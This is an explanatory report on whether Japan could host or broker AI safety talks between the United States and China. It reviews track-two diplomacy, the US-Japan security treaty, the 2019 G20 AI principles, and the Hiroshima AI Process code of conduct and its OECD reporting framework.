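# Japan as a host for AI safety talks between the United States and China

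## What a neutral venue is, and why Japan has been suggested as one

Officials and analysts have suggested Japan, among other countries, as a host or go-between for talks between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. The two countries lead the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but have little experience discussing its dangers with each other. In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The newsletter AI Safety in China later noted that the agenda and format remained unclear. Earlier attempts had turned into exchanges of grievances or broken down over unrelated issues, as the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote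 in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

A neutral venue is a place where rival parties will meet because neither thinks that the host's presence or location puts it at a disadvantage. Japan has been suggested because of its record in AI diplomacy. Under its presidency in 2023, the G7 agreed the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. In 2024 Japan founded an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises the government on their risks. But Japan is also a treaty ally of the United States, which makes it harder for it to qualify as neutral. It is unclear what kind of meeting, if any, Japan could host that both sides would attend.

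### Tracks, hosts, bridges and mediators

Practitioners sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, such as the dialogue Beijing announced in May 2026. Track two means unofficial talks among scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff. According to Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, the American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term in 1981 to help his sceptical colleagues understand such meetings. The best-known success is probably the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), those talks began on track two and had become official by the time they finished.

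In track 1.5 talks, officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later the Pacific Forum ran such talks between China and the United States on nuclear strategy from 2004 to 2019. Serving officials and military officers met with retired officials and think-tank experts.

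These labels do not have precise meanings. The practitioners' handbook *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) lists other uses of "track 1.5", including for private people who act as go-betweens with official authority. Jones doubts that any definition of track two could cover every case.

A third country can help with such talks as a host, a bridge or a mediator, and proposals for Japan tend not to distinguish between these roles. A host provides the place and the invitation. South Korea was the host on 30 October 2025, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at an airport terminal in Busan (White House photograph in MacCarthy and Schonander, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026). A bridge drafts rules that both sides can accept. The drafters of the Hiroshima texts did this for parties on friendlier terms than the United States and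 China. According to an article by the Government of Japan, they kept some of the wording abstract so that people with different views could agree to it.

A mediator takes part in the bargaining itself. Burgess and Burgess describe how the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began by holding informal conversations and building personal relationships during the war between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels, and ended up running the peace talks. Mediating in this way takes much more trust from both parties than lending them a place to meet, such as an airport terminal.

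### What makes a host acceptable

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is the closest thing to a manual for AI talks of this kind. It is a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and it covers meetings between people from US and Chinese institutions, mostly technical people, none of whom represents a government. Guest and colleagues drew on the track-two handbooks, their own knowledge of AI governance and past events. The most useful of these events was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the handbooks mostly deal with violent conflicts, often inside one country, and that they themselves had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Their advice is informed, but nobody has tested it experimentally.

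Read alongside Burgess and Burgess, it gives five conditions for a host: both sides accept the host, delegates can get visas and their governments' permission to travel, the discussion stays confidential, the host has technical and diplomatic standing, and the meetings can recur.

Guest and colleagues, following Jones, define neutral ground as a place that neither side sees as giving the other more symbolic control. They name Singapore and Switzerland as examples, since both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. A venue's sources of money can also affect whether it seems neutral. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as biased towards communism. Other people thought Pugwash was too anti-communist, which suggests how hard it is to seem neutral to everyone.

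Even unofficial talks need government permission, because the host can deny participants entry and their home governments can stop them from leaving. Burgess and Burgess warn that the effort will fail if participants have to travel and governments refuse them passports or visas. Visa problems did keep some would-be participants out of Pugwash. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than American ones, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash, so Beijing's consent probably matters almost as much for a track-two meeting as for an official one. Americans face a mostly theoretical constraint of their own, the Logan Act of 1799. Jones explains that under the act, citizens can be imprisoned for up to three years if they deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence a dispute with the United States.

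Confidentiality usually means the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Forum for Cooperation on AI followed it at a dialogue on 23 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Organisers can go further and keep some names off the public list of participants, since a scientist who meets scientists from a rival country may face repercussions at home. Guest and colleagues do not think it possible or desirable to hide the names from governments. A host state can easily keep the press out, but it will have much more trouble convincing visitors that its own officials will not pass on what they learn, especially if it is allied with the other side.

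Guest and colleagues care more about the technical standing of the people involved than that of the place. They want facilitators who can bring in research findings that some participants may not know, for instance on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also want participants with good connections to the groups that the talks are meant to influence. A host country with a serious research community and a working safety institute can supply some of those people. Diplomatic standing matters after the talks end, when somebody has to take the ideas to a ministry. Jennifer Staats of USIP has found that unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process.

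Repeated meetings matter because trust builds slowly. People who meet repeatedly form stronger relationships and already know the ground rules, although Guest and colleagues also see some value in including new participants. The China–US nuclear dialogue lasted fifteen years. The host of such a series has to stay acceptable to both sides through changes of government and periods of poor relations, including its own with one of the parties.

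These conditions matter much less for track one. Governments choose their own delegates, have their own arrangements for summits and security, and seldom use the Chatham House Rule with each other. Guest and colleagues suspect that secrecy could do more harm than good in intergovernmental meetings because it weakens accountability. Leaders also do not always need neutral ground, as Trump showed by travelling to Beijing for the May 2026 summit. If a third country has something special to offer Washington and Beijing, it is more likely to be in track 1.5 or track two talks.

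### Japan's treaty with the United States

Japan is a treaty ally of the United States, not a neutral state. In Article V of the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), each country declares that it would act to meet the common danger if either were attacked in territory under Japan's administration. Article VI lets American land, air and naval forces use bases in Japan, with the stated purposes of defending Japan and contributing to "the maintenance of international peace and security in the Far East". Under Article IV, either government can call for consultations when it sees a threat to that peace.

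Japan does have some say over the bases. In notes exchanged on the day the treaty was signed, Washington agreed to consult Tokyo before making any major change in its deployments to Japan or using the bases for combat operations other than those under Article V. Since 1970 either party has been free to end the treaty on one year's notice, but neither has done so. Japan's Ministry of Defense calls the alliance "the axis of Japan's foreign policy" in *Significance of the Japan-U.S. Security Arrangements*.

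Japan's security treaty with the United States does not restrict whom Japan may invite or what its guests may discuss. The difficulty is political, because a Chinese delegation would be meeting in a country that hosts American bases and has a standing commitment to consult the United States about security in the region.

Even so, an aligned state can be an acceptable host. Jones's test concerns what the parties perceive, and a party may decide that an alliance does not matter for a given meeting. Xi evidently decided something like this about Busan, since the Japanese defence ministry lists South Korea among America's allies in the region. But Busan is a narrow precedent, because the two presidents who met there had their own staff and agenda. A week of candid discussion among scientists would depend far more on the host for everything from visas to the guest list.

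A host arguably does not need to be neutral at all. Jones advises facilitators to be impartial without being neutral, treating everyone fairly and saying so openly if they hold a strong view. Burgess and Burgess describe how the American peacebuilder John Paul Lederach went to Guatemala to teach mediation as a job for a neutral outsider. He learned from his trainees that people in the region were more comfortable with a mediator from their own community, whose attachments everybody knew. By analogy, Japan's alliance with the United States might do less damage because it is public. But Jones was advising individuals, and Japan's promise to help defend territory alongside one of the participants is a stronger tie than a facilitator's opinion.

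How much Japan's alliance with the United States matters depends on Japan's role in the talks. Burgess and Burgess want a mediator to show that it has no stake in the outcome that would hinder the participants, and Japan could hardly claim that about a contest between its ally and its largest neighbour. If it acted as a go-between, it would face suspicion over every clause it drafted. The most plausible version of the proposal is that Japan provides only a conference room and visas, and leaves the agenda and chairing to an organisation that both sides trust, which would give it far fewer chances to tilt the result.

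The choice of participants could undermine a venue's neutrality. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting experts from third countries, partly so that participants are less likely to treat the event as a contest between the United States and China. But they note that, apart from those two, the ten countries that had produced the most AI research were all clear US allies except India. A meeting of the obvious experts may therefore feel skewed against China wherever it takes place, and holding it in Tokyo would add to the imbalance. Organisers could invite more people from neutral or China-allied countries, but they might lose some relevant expertise.

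### Who has suggested Japan, and for what

The proposal that comes closest to naming Japan as a host dates from June 2023, when the Pacific Forum, which had helped to run the China–US nuclear dialogue, held a webinar on data and AI with a research group at the University of Tokyo. The summary in *US-Japan Cyber Forum Virtual Series* (2023) says Japan has "convening power" that could keep channels open between scientific communities. It describes Tokyo as "uniquely positioned to facilitate AI trust-building exchanges" and adds that it could perhaps also coordinate a more harmonious dialogue between the United States and China on AI standards and safety. Japan would be acting as a host for the exchanges, most naturally on track two, while coordinating a dialogue on standards is closer to bridging.

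The argument for this suggestion is thin. Pacific Forum gives one reason, that some Japanese researchers still worked with Chinese experts and institutions, but concedes that this might become harder as US–China competition intensified. The summary does not address whether Beijing would agree. The suggestion also comes from inside the US–Japan alliance, in which Japan is the junior partner. The US Embassy in Tokyo supported the event, and none of the three speakers came from a Chinese institution. The summary describes China as a strategic competitor and coordinated screening of outbound investment as a promising area for US–Japan cooperation. The two staff members who wrote the summary called it preliminary and "not a consensus document".

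In the Government of Japan's 2024 article on the Hiroshima AI Process, Yutaka Matsuo placed Japan in the "middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean towards regulating it. Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, said Japan favours developing and using AI while working actively on its safety. His remark was not about China and the United States. If he is right, Japan is well placed for bridging, which means helping governments that want different levels of regulation agree on a text. It could still be unable to persuade China to send a delegation.

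At a conference near Tokyo on 12 June 2026, Masaaki Taira, a member of Japan's lower house and a former minister for digital affairs and for cybersecurity, listed four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve on their own, and the loss of human control. According to the organiser's account in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he called for international governance of AI, modelled on that of nuclear weapons, and insisted that China take part. He argued that if only the West tightened its rules, the result would be imbalance instead of safety.

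Taira offered the Hiroshima AI Process, rather than a venue, as Japan's contribution. He was also claiming that Japan could act as a bridge, which is awkward because the process came out of the G7, and China is not a member.

In Japan's one explicit offer to host, a Japanese representative promised an AI summit in Japan "at the earliest opportunity", according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Many governments would attend that summit, and the American and Chinese delegates might not speak to each other. The idea of Japan hosting talks between the two countries therefore rests mainly on the Pacific Forum's summary. Neither that summary nor the two Japanese statements indicates what Beijing thinks.

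## The 2019 G20 meetings in Japan, where the US and China endorsed the same AI principles

In 2019 Japan held the rotating presidency of the G20, a group of nineteen countries and the European Union that includes the United States and China. At a ministerial meeting in Tsukuba and then at a leaders' summit in Osaka, the two countries endorsed the same short set of AI principles. Trump and Xi also used the Osaka summit for their own talks on trade. The 2019 meetings are probably the best precedent for Japan hosting AI talks between the two governments, but neither government gave up much to take part.

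### From Takamatsu to the OECD

The principles go back to a meeting of G7 ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Sanae Takaichi, who was then Japan's communications minister and became prime minister in October 2025, chaired the meeting and gave her colleagues a one-page list of eight principles for AI research and development. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the list as *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The eight were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant humans should be able to control networked AI systems, and safety meant the systems should not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.

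The ministers did not adopt the list. Their G7 joint declaration (2016) mentions AI only in a paragraph on emerging technologies, where they promised to encourage research and consider its wider social and economic effects. According to The Japan Times (2016), Takaichi said that her peers had generally supported her call for further discussion. Tsuchiya (2018) went a little further in slides for an international forum, writing that the participating countries had agreed that the G7 should lead discussions towards a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". These accounts are compatible if the ministers agreed only to keep talking.

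At the closing press conference, published as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said the G7 should develop the principles with other international bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market democracies. The OECD took up the work. According to the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), OECD official Karine Perset told a Berlin session in November 2019 that the organisation's work on AI began after the 2016 meeting, and that Japan had encouraged it to analyse the subject and organise events. Her confirmation is useful because most accounts of Japan's role come from Japanese officials.

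In 2018 the OECD set up an expert group with members from about twenty governments and from business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies. The OECD's 36 member countries and six partners adopted the resulting principles in May 2019. China was not among them, as The Japan Times (2019) noted when the Tsukuba talks opened.

### Tsukuba and the content of the principles

The Tsukuba meeting took place on 8 and 9 June 2019, and every G20 member attended. In their G20 *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), the ministers committed to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles they attached as an annex. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) that this was the first time the G20 had agreed on AI principles.

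The first half of the annex, the *G20 AI Principles* (2019), contains five principles for "AI actors", roughly the people and organisations that develop or run AI systems:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights.
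- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the result.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly, without "unreasonable safety risk", in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks throughout a system's life.
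- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for following the other four principles.

The second half contains five recommendations for governments. They should invest in research, build up the digital infrastructure that AI needs, adopt policies that help trustworthy systems reach the market, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

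The G20 principles came almost entirely from the OECD, as a footnote acknowledges. At the Berlin session, Perset described the two sets of principles as similar. The moderator, Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 discussions on AI, corrected her, saying that "actually, they are identical". Japan contributed by starting the process in 2016 and bringing the finished text to a wider group that included China.

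Human control of AI systems, one of Takaichi's ideas, lost prominence along the way. None of the five principles is devoted to it. The closest they come is a mention, under human-centred values, of safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". The ministers do not seem to have spent much time on the subject either. Iida's slides on the meetings, *Ｇ２０茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合および大阪サミットの結果について* (2019), report that many countries praised AI's potential and that developing countries worried about jobs and inequality. The summary does not mention losing control of AI or biological weapons, two of the risks that Taira listed in 2026. The United States and China agreed about AI in general, well before today's frontier models existed.

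### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

The endorsement is weakly worded. At the top of the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them. So the advice that governments should "actively cooperate" on trustworthy AI, the part most relevant to US–China talks, received the least support.

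Three weeks later, in paragraph 12 of the *G20 Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), the leaders repeated the commitment to a human-centred approach and said they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". Neither country promised to pass a law, test a system or tell the other about an accident. The ministers had said they would "endeavor" to work together on research and policy and to share information through an online repository of digital policies. The principles had no deadline and no procedure for checking whether anyone followed them.

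The shared text did not bring the two governments' views of AI much closer. At the Berlin session five months later, Robert Strayer, a US deputy assistant secretary of state, praised Japan for the G20 principles. In the same speech, he described the OECD text as the work of democracies with shared values and accused China of using facial recognition to identify people and send them to camps. He treated the principles as distinguishing democracies from China, even though China had endorsed them.

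### The Osaka Track on data flows

In Osaka, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe also wanted international rules for what he called "data free flow with trust", under which data would move freely across borders with protection for privacy, intellectual property and security. On 28 June he launched the "Osaka Track", a process meant to advance talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Japan Times (2019) described him sitting between Trump and Xi at the launch.

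The *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019) lists 24 signatories, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. Seven were guests at the summit, not G20 members. The signatories committed to promoting policy discussions and seeking a "high standard agreement" at the WTO, but did not promise to let any particular data cross a border. By then, 78 WTO members had joined a statement, first issued that January, supporting e-commerce talks.

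That probably explains how China could sign. At the launch, Xi defended each country's right to manage data for itself, while Trump backed Abe's plan and stressed 5G network security, which The Japan Times interpreted as a criticism of the Chinese company Huawei. Minutes later, both leaders endorsed the process, although they had described quite different aims for it.

India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track declaration. Egypt, a guest at the summit, also refused, according to Scroll.in's *G20 summit*. An Indonesian foreign ministry official told The Jakarta Post, in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (2019), that negotiations must protect Indonesians' personal data from exploitation by "countries mastering digital technology". India and South Africa preferred to work through a WTO e-commerce programme dating from 1998, according to the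 Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the Osaka Track. Palit (2019) pointed out that China's position on data flows resembled that of the three G20 members that refused. Unlike China, those three had also stayed out of the new WTO talks.

All three did accept the leaders' declaration, which also endorses data free flow with trust but calls for respect for domestic as well as international law and reaffirms the importance of the 1998 programme. Every G20 member agreed to the declaration after Japan accommodated their objections, but the three would not support Japan's own initiative. A senior Japanese official told The Japan Times that Japan had downgraded the initiative's launch to a secondary event to avoid ostracising undecided countries.

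### The Trump–Xi meeting

On 29 June Trump and Xi met in Osaka for 80 minutes, according to MPR News' *Trump holds off on more China tariffs* (2019). Their governments had been in a trade war for about a year, and talks had stalled after eleven rounds, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2019). The two leaders agreed to restart the talks, and the United States kept its existing tariffs but held off new ones on some $300 billion of Chinese goods. Trump also said that American companies could keep selling to Huawei, according to the White House transcript of his press conference.

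The two sides described the result differently. Trump told reporters that China would start buying a "tremendous amount" of American farm produce almost immediately. *Xi Jinping Meets with President Donald Trump of the United States (US)* (2019), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes this only as an American hope that China can increase its imports. The Chinese account also covers Taiwan, North Korea and the treatment of Chinese students, but not AI, although both men had just welcomed the G20 principles. The truce lasted until 1 August, when Trump announced a new 10% tariff on most of the remaining Chinese imports, but the talks continued and led to a partial trade deal in January 2020.

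Japan's role was to provide the occasion, and the Chinese account names only Chinese and American officials as present. Still, Xi seemed comfortable with the location. He opened by recalling that Chinese and American table tennis players had become friends at the 1971 world championships in Nagoya, "just over 100 kilometers from here", according to the White House (2019) transcript. Those contacts began the "ping-pong diplomacy" that preceded diplomatic relations.

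The US–Japan alliance did not keep Xi away, although it drew attention that day. At his press conference a few hours later, Trump complained that the security treaty was unfair because Japan did not have to fight for the United States, and said he had told Abe that they would have to change it. As in Busan six years later, Trump and Xi needed little from the host beyond a room and security.

### Why it worked, and what still holds

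The United States and China probably endorsed the same principles in Japan mainly because Japan did not have to decide whether to invite China. Both countries attend G20 summits as members, wherever they take place, so Xi could come to Osaka without accepting Japan as a neutral host. China also had a stake in the subject, since the G20's work on the digital economy began under China's presidency in 2016. The G20's membership is still fixed, but its presidency rotates and the United States holds it in 2026, so Japan cannot call a summit when it wants one. If Japan organised a separate meeting on AI safety, it would have to choose whom to invite, and China could decline without giving up a seat it already held.

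Japan was also able to offer a text already written at the OECD, so it did not have to negotiate every clause between Washington and Beijing. The text was hardly neutral, because the United States had already adopted it through the OECD and China had not. Putting the G20's name on it may have made it easier for China to accept. A host could still use the 2019 principles as a starting point, since both governments have endorsed them, but they offer little guidance on testing frontier models or responding to a serious accident. Japan's later and more detailed text, the Hiroshima AI Process, came from the G7, which does not include China, so it lacks that joint endorsement.

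Agreement was easier because the principles imposed no binding duties. Japan could easily repeat that today, especially in track 1.5 or track two talks. But people in such talks have to be willing to speak openly, and the Osaka meetings did little to test that. The delegates were officials with prepared positions and their governments' approval to travel, so Japan did not have to get individual scientists into the country or protect what they said. It also did not have to keep a series of meetings going, because the presidency passed to Saudi Arabia for 2020. Of the five conditions for a host, Japan showed most clearly that it had the diplomatic standing. It had pursued the subject for three years, and Iida got a group with very different views of AI to agree on a text.

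Relations between Tokyo and Beijing were also improving in 2019. Two days before seeing Trump, Xi told Abe that their countries "share more and more common interests and concerns", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with Prime Minster Shinzo Abe of Japan* (2019). It is hard to tell how much this improvement mattered. Xi would probably have attended the G20 summit anyway, and China and the United States both endorsed the AI principles despite their bad relations with each other. The Osaka Track is better evidence that goodwill helped, because it was Abe's personal project and China could have stayed out, as India did. But China was already taking part in the WTO talks and gave up little by signing. An invitation to AI safety talks in Japan would be more like the Osaka Track than the summit, because China could simply refuse, and Japan would now be asking during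 a bitter dispute that the two governments have been in since November 2025.

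## The Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's AI partnerships in Asia

Japan's strongest claim to a role in AI diplomacy is the Hiroshima AI Process. Its code of conduct covers frontier AI in far more detail than the G20 AI Principles. But the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, wrote the code without China. Japan has since brought dozens of other governments, many of them Asian but not including China, into a looser group that supports the process.

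### How the G7 agreed on a code in 2023

When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT were spreading quickly and the members had different plans for regulating AI. According to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the European Union was working on a binding AI Act that would ban some systems, and Canada had proposed a binding law on high-impact uses. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. A company selling the same model in all these places might have had to satisfy several sets of rules.

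The G7 began with fact-finding. The OECD reviewed the risks and opportunities of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in a report subtitled *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, which ministers welcomed as a first step. Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, thinks such groundwork matters more than summit declarations, which rarely lead to lasting cooperation on their own. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Takemi argues that the questionnaires, consultations and meetings helped participants build a shared vocabulary.

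The negotiations took about seven months. Ministers agreed on interim results in September, according to *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), an annual white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In October, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and his communications minister presented the work at an internet governance conference in Kyoto, where the minister promised to keep collecting opinions. The G7 leaders issued a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct on 30 October 2023. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

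In December the G7 combined this work in the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct and joint projects, for instance on labelling AI-generated content. The principles are short, general statements. Eleven concern developers, and the code turns these into more detailed instructions. The G7 added a twelfth, on using AI responsibly, when it extended the principles to everyone who works with AI.

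The G7 members could agree partly because they left each other considerable room to regulate AI differently. They did not define an advanced AI system precisely, made the code voluntary, and wrote into it that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing it. The European Union could continue with its binding law while the United States relied on promises from companies. CSIS found that the code overlapped heavily with the members' existing rules and guidelines, so none of them had to give up much. Japan usefully got seven governments and the European Union to describe good practice in the same terms, but they were allies or close partners who already agreed on most of the substance.

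### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. The first and most detailed is about testing. A company developing a new model should test it at several points, in a secure environment, and especially before release. It should use outside testers as well as its own, and methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It should also keep records of its data, processes and decisions so that others can trace what it did. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for the tests to cover "as appropriate":

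- help with developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models copying themselves or training other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
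- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city, community or field of activity

When it releases the model, the company should publish a transparency report covering the safety evaluations and their results, what the model can and cannot do, its likely effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. Where the technology allows, the company should also watermark the model's output or otherwise help people recognise it as AI-generated.

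After release, the company should watch for misuse and new vulnerabilities. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who find flaws, as software companies do with bug bounties. The company should record incidents and share information about dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers, while protecting trade secrets.

Throughout, the company needs a published policy on managing risk and staff who know how to follow it. The G7 also wants it to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. That protection should include physical security, cybersecurity and a programme for detecting insider threats. The remaining, broader actions are to fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, help develop technical standards, and respect privacy and copyright in training data.

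A company can decide for itself how to comply with much of this, since the text repeatedly uses phrases like "where appropriate" and "are encouraged to". The G7 tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not define "substantial", appoint anyone to decide, or set a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

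Still, the list of risks would make a reasonable agenda for talks between American and Chinese experts. Most of the risks raise technical questions about what a model can do, which experts could discuss without taking a position on democracy. The list includes two of the four dangers that Taira named in 2026, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its item on self-copying models is close to a third, AI that evolves on its own. The G7 did not list the loss of human control as a risk in its own right.

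The political passages would be harder to use. Under the code, organisations should respect democracy and the rule of law when they build AI, and should not use it to undermine "democratic values". China accepted similar wording in the G20 principles, but the code also calls for developers to test for and prevent threats to those values. Chinese officials would probably want to know who decides what counts as such a threat.

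### How companies report on what they do

In March 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency, ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework in February 2025.

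Under the OECD's rules, an organisation can report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, the source of the G20 principles. China meets none of these conditions, so a Chinese developer could not report from its home country, though its subsidiary in an eligible country perhaps could.

The organisation then answers 39 questions in seven sections. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe them, the sections cover:

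1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. telling users about a system's capabilities and limits
4. internal governance and handling incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and social risks
7. benefits to people and the wider world

The answers are open-ended and have no length limit, but the organisation must attest that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the full report and lists the organisation on its website, but states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Organisations must report every year, and the OECD can delist those that stop reporting or are found to have given false information.

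Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, between February and April 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and seven Japanese companies. Fayston Preparatory School, a private school in South Korea, also took part, which suggests that the OECD interpreted "organisations developing advanced AI systems" broadly.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarised the organisations' reports. Large companies tended to concentrate on risks to society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and smaller organisations on risks in their own sector. More organisations were using AI to test other AI systems. All reported several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments and monitoring. Companies that sell to consumers often published detailed information about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to share it privately with clients. Disclosure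 about training data was patchy. A few big technology companies did most of the work on watermarks and similar tools.

These findings describe what companies chose to write about themselves, and the reports are hard to compare. By late November 2025 there were 24 reports, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Bogen and colleagues found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses using AI, and several marked multiple questions as not applicable. Researchers at the University of Tokyo had proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participating companies objected.

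The OECD tried to fix some of this with version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire is simpler and more structured. It separates companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use AI, so that each can answer the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. For comparison, CAIDP counted 25 published reports at the start of that month.

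Version 2.0 should lead to more reports and make them easier to compare, but the OECD designed it mainly to attract small and medium-sized businesses. A small firm that uses another company's model can tell the OECD little about biological weapons or models that copy themselves. The framework is becoming a general tool for responsible business. That may well be worthwhile, but AI safety talks between the United States and China would be about a handful of frontier developers. Organisers of such talks could borrow the first two sections of the questionnaire and ask people from American and Chinese companies to compare their answers in private.

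### The Friends Group

Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. The group started with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. To join, a government only has to support the "spirit" of the process. Membership grew to 57 countries and the European Union by October 2025 and to 66 countries and regions by March 2026.

*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the United States as a member of the Friends Group as of October 2025, but not China, Russia or South Africa. The ministry's account of the group's March 2026 meeting does not indicate that China has joined since. The ministry's reports on the group's two meetings in Tokyo also do not mention inviting China, so it is unclear whether China declined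 an invitation or Japan never offered one.

The list shows that Japan has won over some governments that were wary of its earlier ideas. India, Indonesia and Egypt refused to sign Abe's Osaka Track declaration on data in 2019, but all three have joined the Friends Group. Joining commits them to little, since supporting the spirit of a voluntary code does not limit what they can do with their own data or laws. Singapore is also a member, and Switzerland sent a minister to the March 2026 meeting, where Brazil was the only observer. Guest and colleagues named Singapore and Switzerland as examples of neutral ground. A country can evidently support the Hiroshima process and still look neutral to Beijing, so Japan's alliance with the United States is a bigger obstacle to hosting than its AI diplomacy.

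The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group first met in person on 27 and 28 February 2025, at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo. Senior officials came from about 40 countries and regions, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025) by NICT, a Japanese government research institute. They presented their national AI policies, discussed what they wanted from global governance, and could visit NICT and the electronics company NEC. Japan also launched a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations, with 16 founding members, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025) by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

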